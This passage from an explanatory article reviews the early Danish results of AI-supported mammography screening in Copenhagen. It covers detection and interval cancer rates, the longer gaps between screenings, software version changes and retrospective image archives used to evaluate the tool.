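Denmark comes closest to routinely linking AI screening with pathology and later cancers. The Copenhagen region introduced AI in November 2021. The software is the first reader for mammograms it rates low-risk, and one radiologist also reads them. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The programme's first results, *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening*, used biopsy and surgery records with at least 180 days of follow-up. This period is long enough to confirm the cancers screening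 detected but too short to count the ones it missed.

Vejborg, who heads the programme, reports results for 53,438 low-risk mammograms up to the end of 2022. Radiologists recalled 215 of the women and found 14 cancers, about one in 3,800 mammograms. All 14 were new or had changed since the previous screening. Radiologists could compare the new mammogram with earlier ones, whereas the AI had only the new one. Pathology linkage is worthwhile because it can reveal specific weaknesses in the tool, such as this one.

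Lauritzen reported two-year results for the whole programme, comparing 156,151 women who had AI-supported screening with about 114,800 screened before AI was introduced. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, and the interval cancer ratio fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. These are the same result, because the ratio is the share of all cancers that screening missed, which is 100% minus sensitivity.

The ratio can fall even if the number of interval cancers does not. Danish screening detected 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women before AI and 7.8 with it. Combined with the ratios, these rates imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods. The whole improvement in sensitivity therefore came from detecting more cancers at screening. Earlier detection could still benefit these women, but the figures do not show that AI reduced the number of interval cancers.

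Longer gaps between screenings may explain part of the increase in detection, because they gave tumours more time to grow. In the early results, the median gap since the previous screening was 845 days before AI and 993 days with it. The longer gap probably does not explain the whole increase, since Vejborg reports that detection also rose among women with a gap of 2.33 to 2.66 years, from 0.64% to 0.96%.

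The most useful figure for judging the AI would be the number of interval cancers among women it rated low-risk, with a review of which ones were visible at screening. Radiologists caught 14 cancers in these women, but the cancers that both they and the AI missed would be among the interval cancers. If these women developed interval cancers at only a third of the programme's overall rate, there would be about 50 among the 53,438, several times the 14 that radiologists caught.

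By the time such results arrive, the software version they describe is out of date. Copenhagen began with version 1.7.0 of the Transpara software and now uses 2.1.0-B. A programme can run the new version on stored mammograms whose outcomes it already knows, as the Norwegian comparison did. Large archives exist for this purpose. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used 257,671 Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018, with cancer confirmed by pathology or ruled out by two years of follow-up. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (2025) used just over a million Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021.

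Such archives become outdated as equipment and patients change, which is why Google's system needed a new threshold in London. Newer mammograms would match current practice better, but where radiologists already use AI, the software has influenced which cancers the archive contains.
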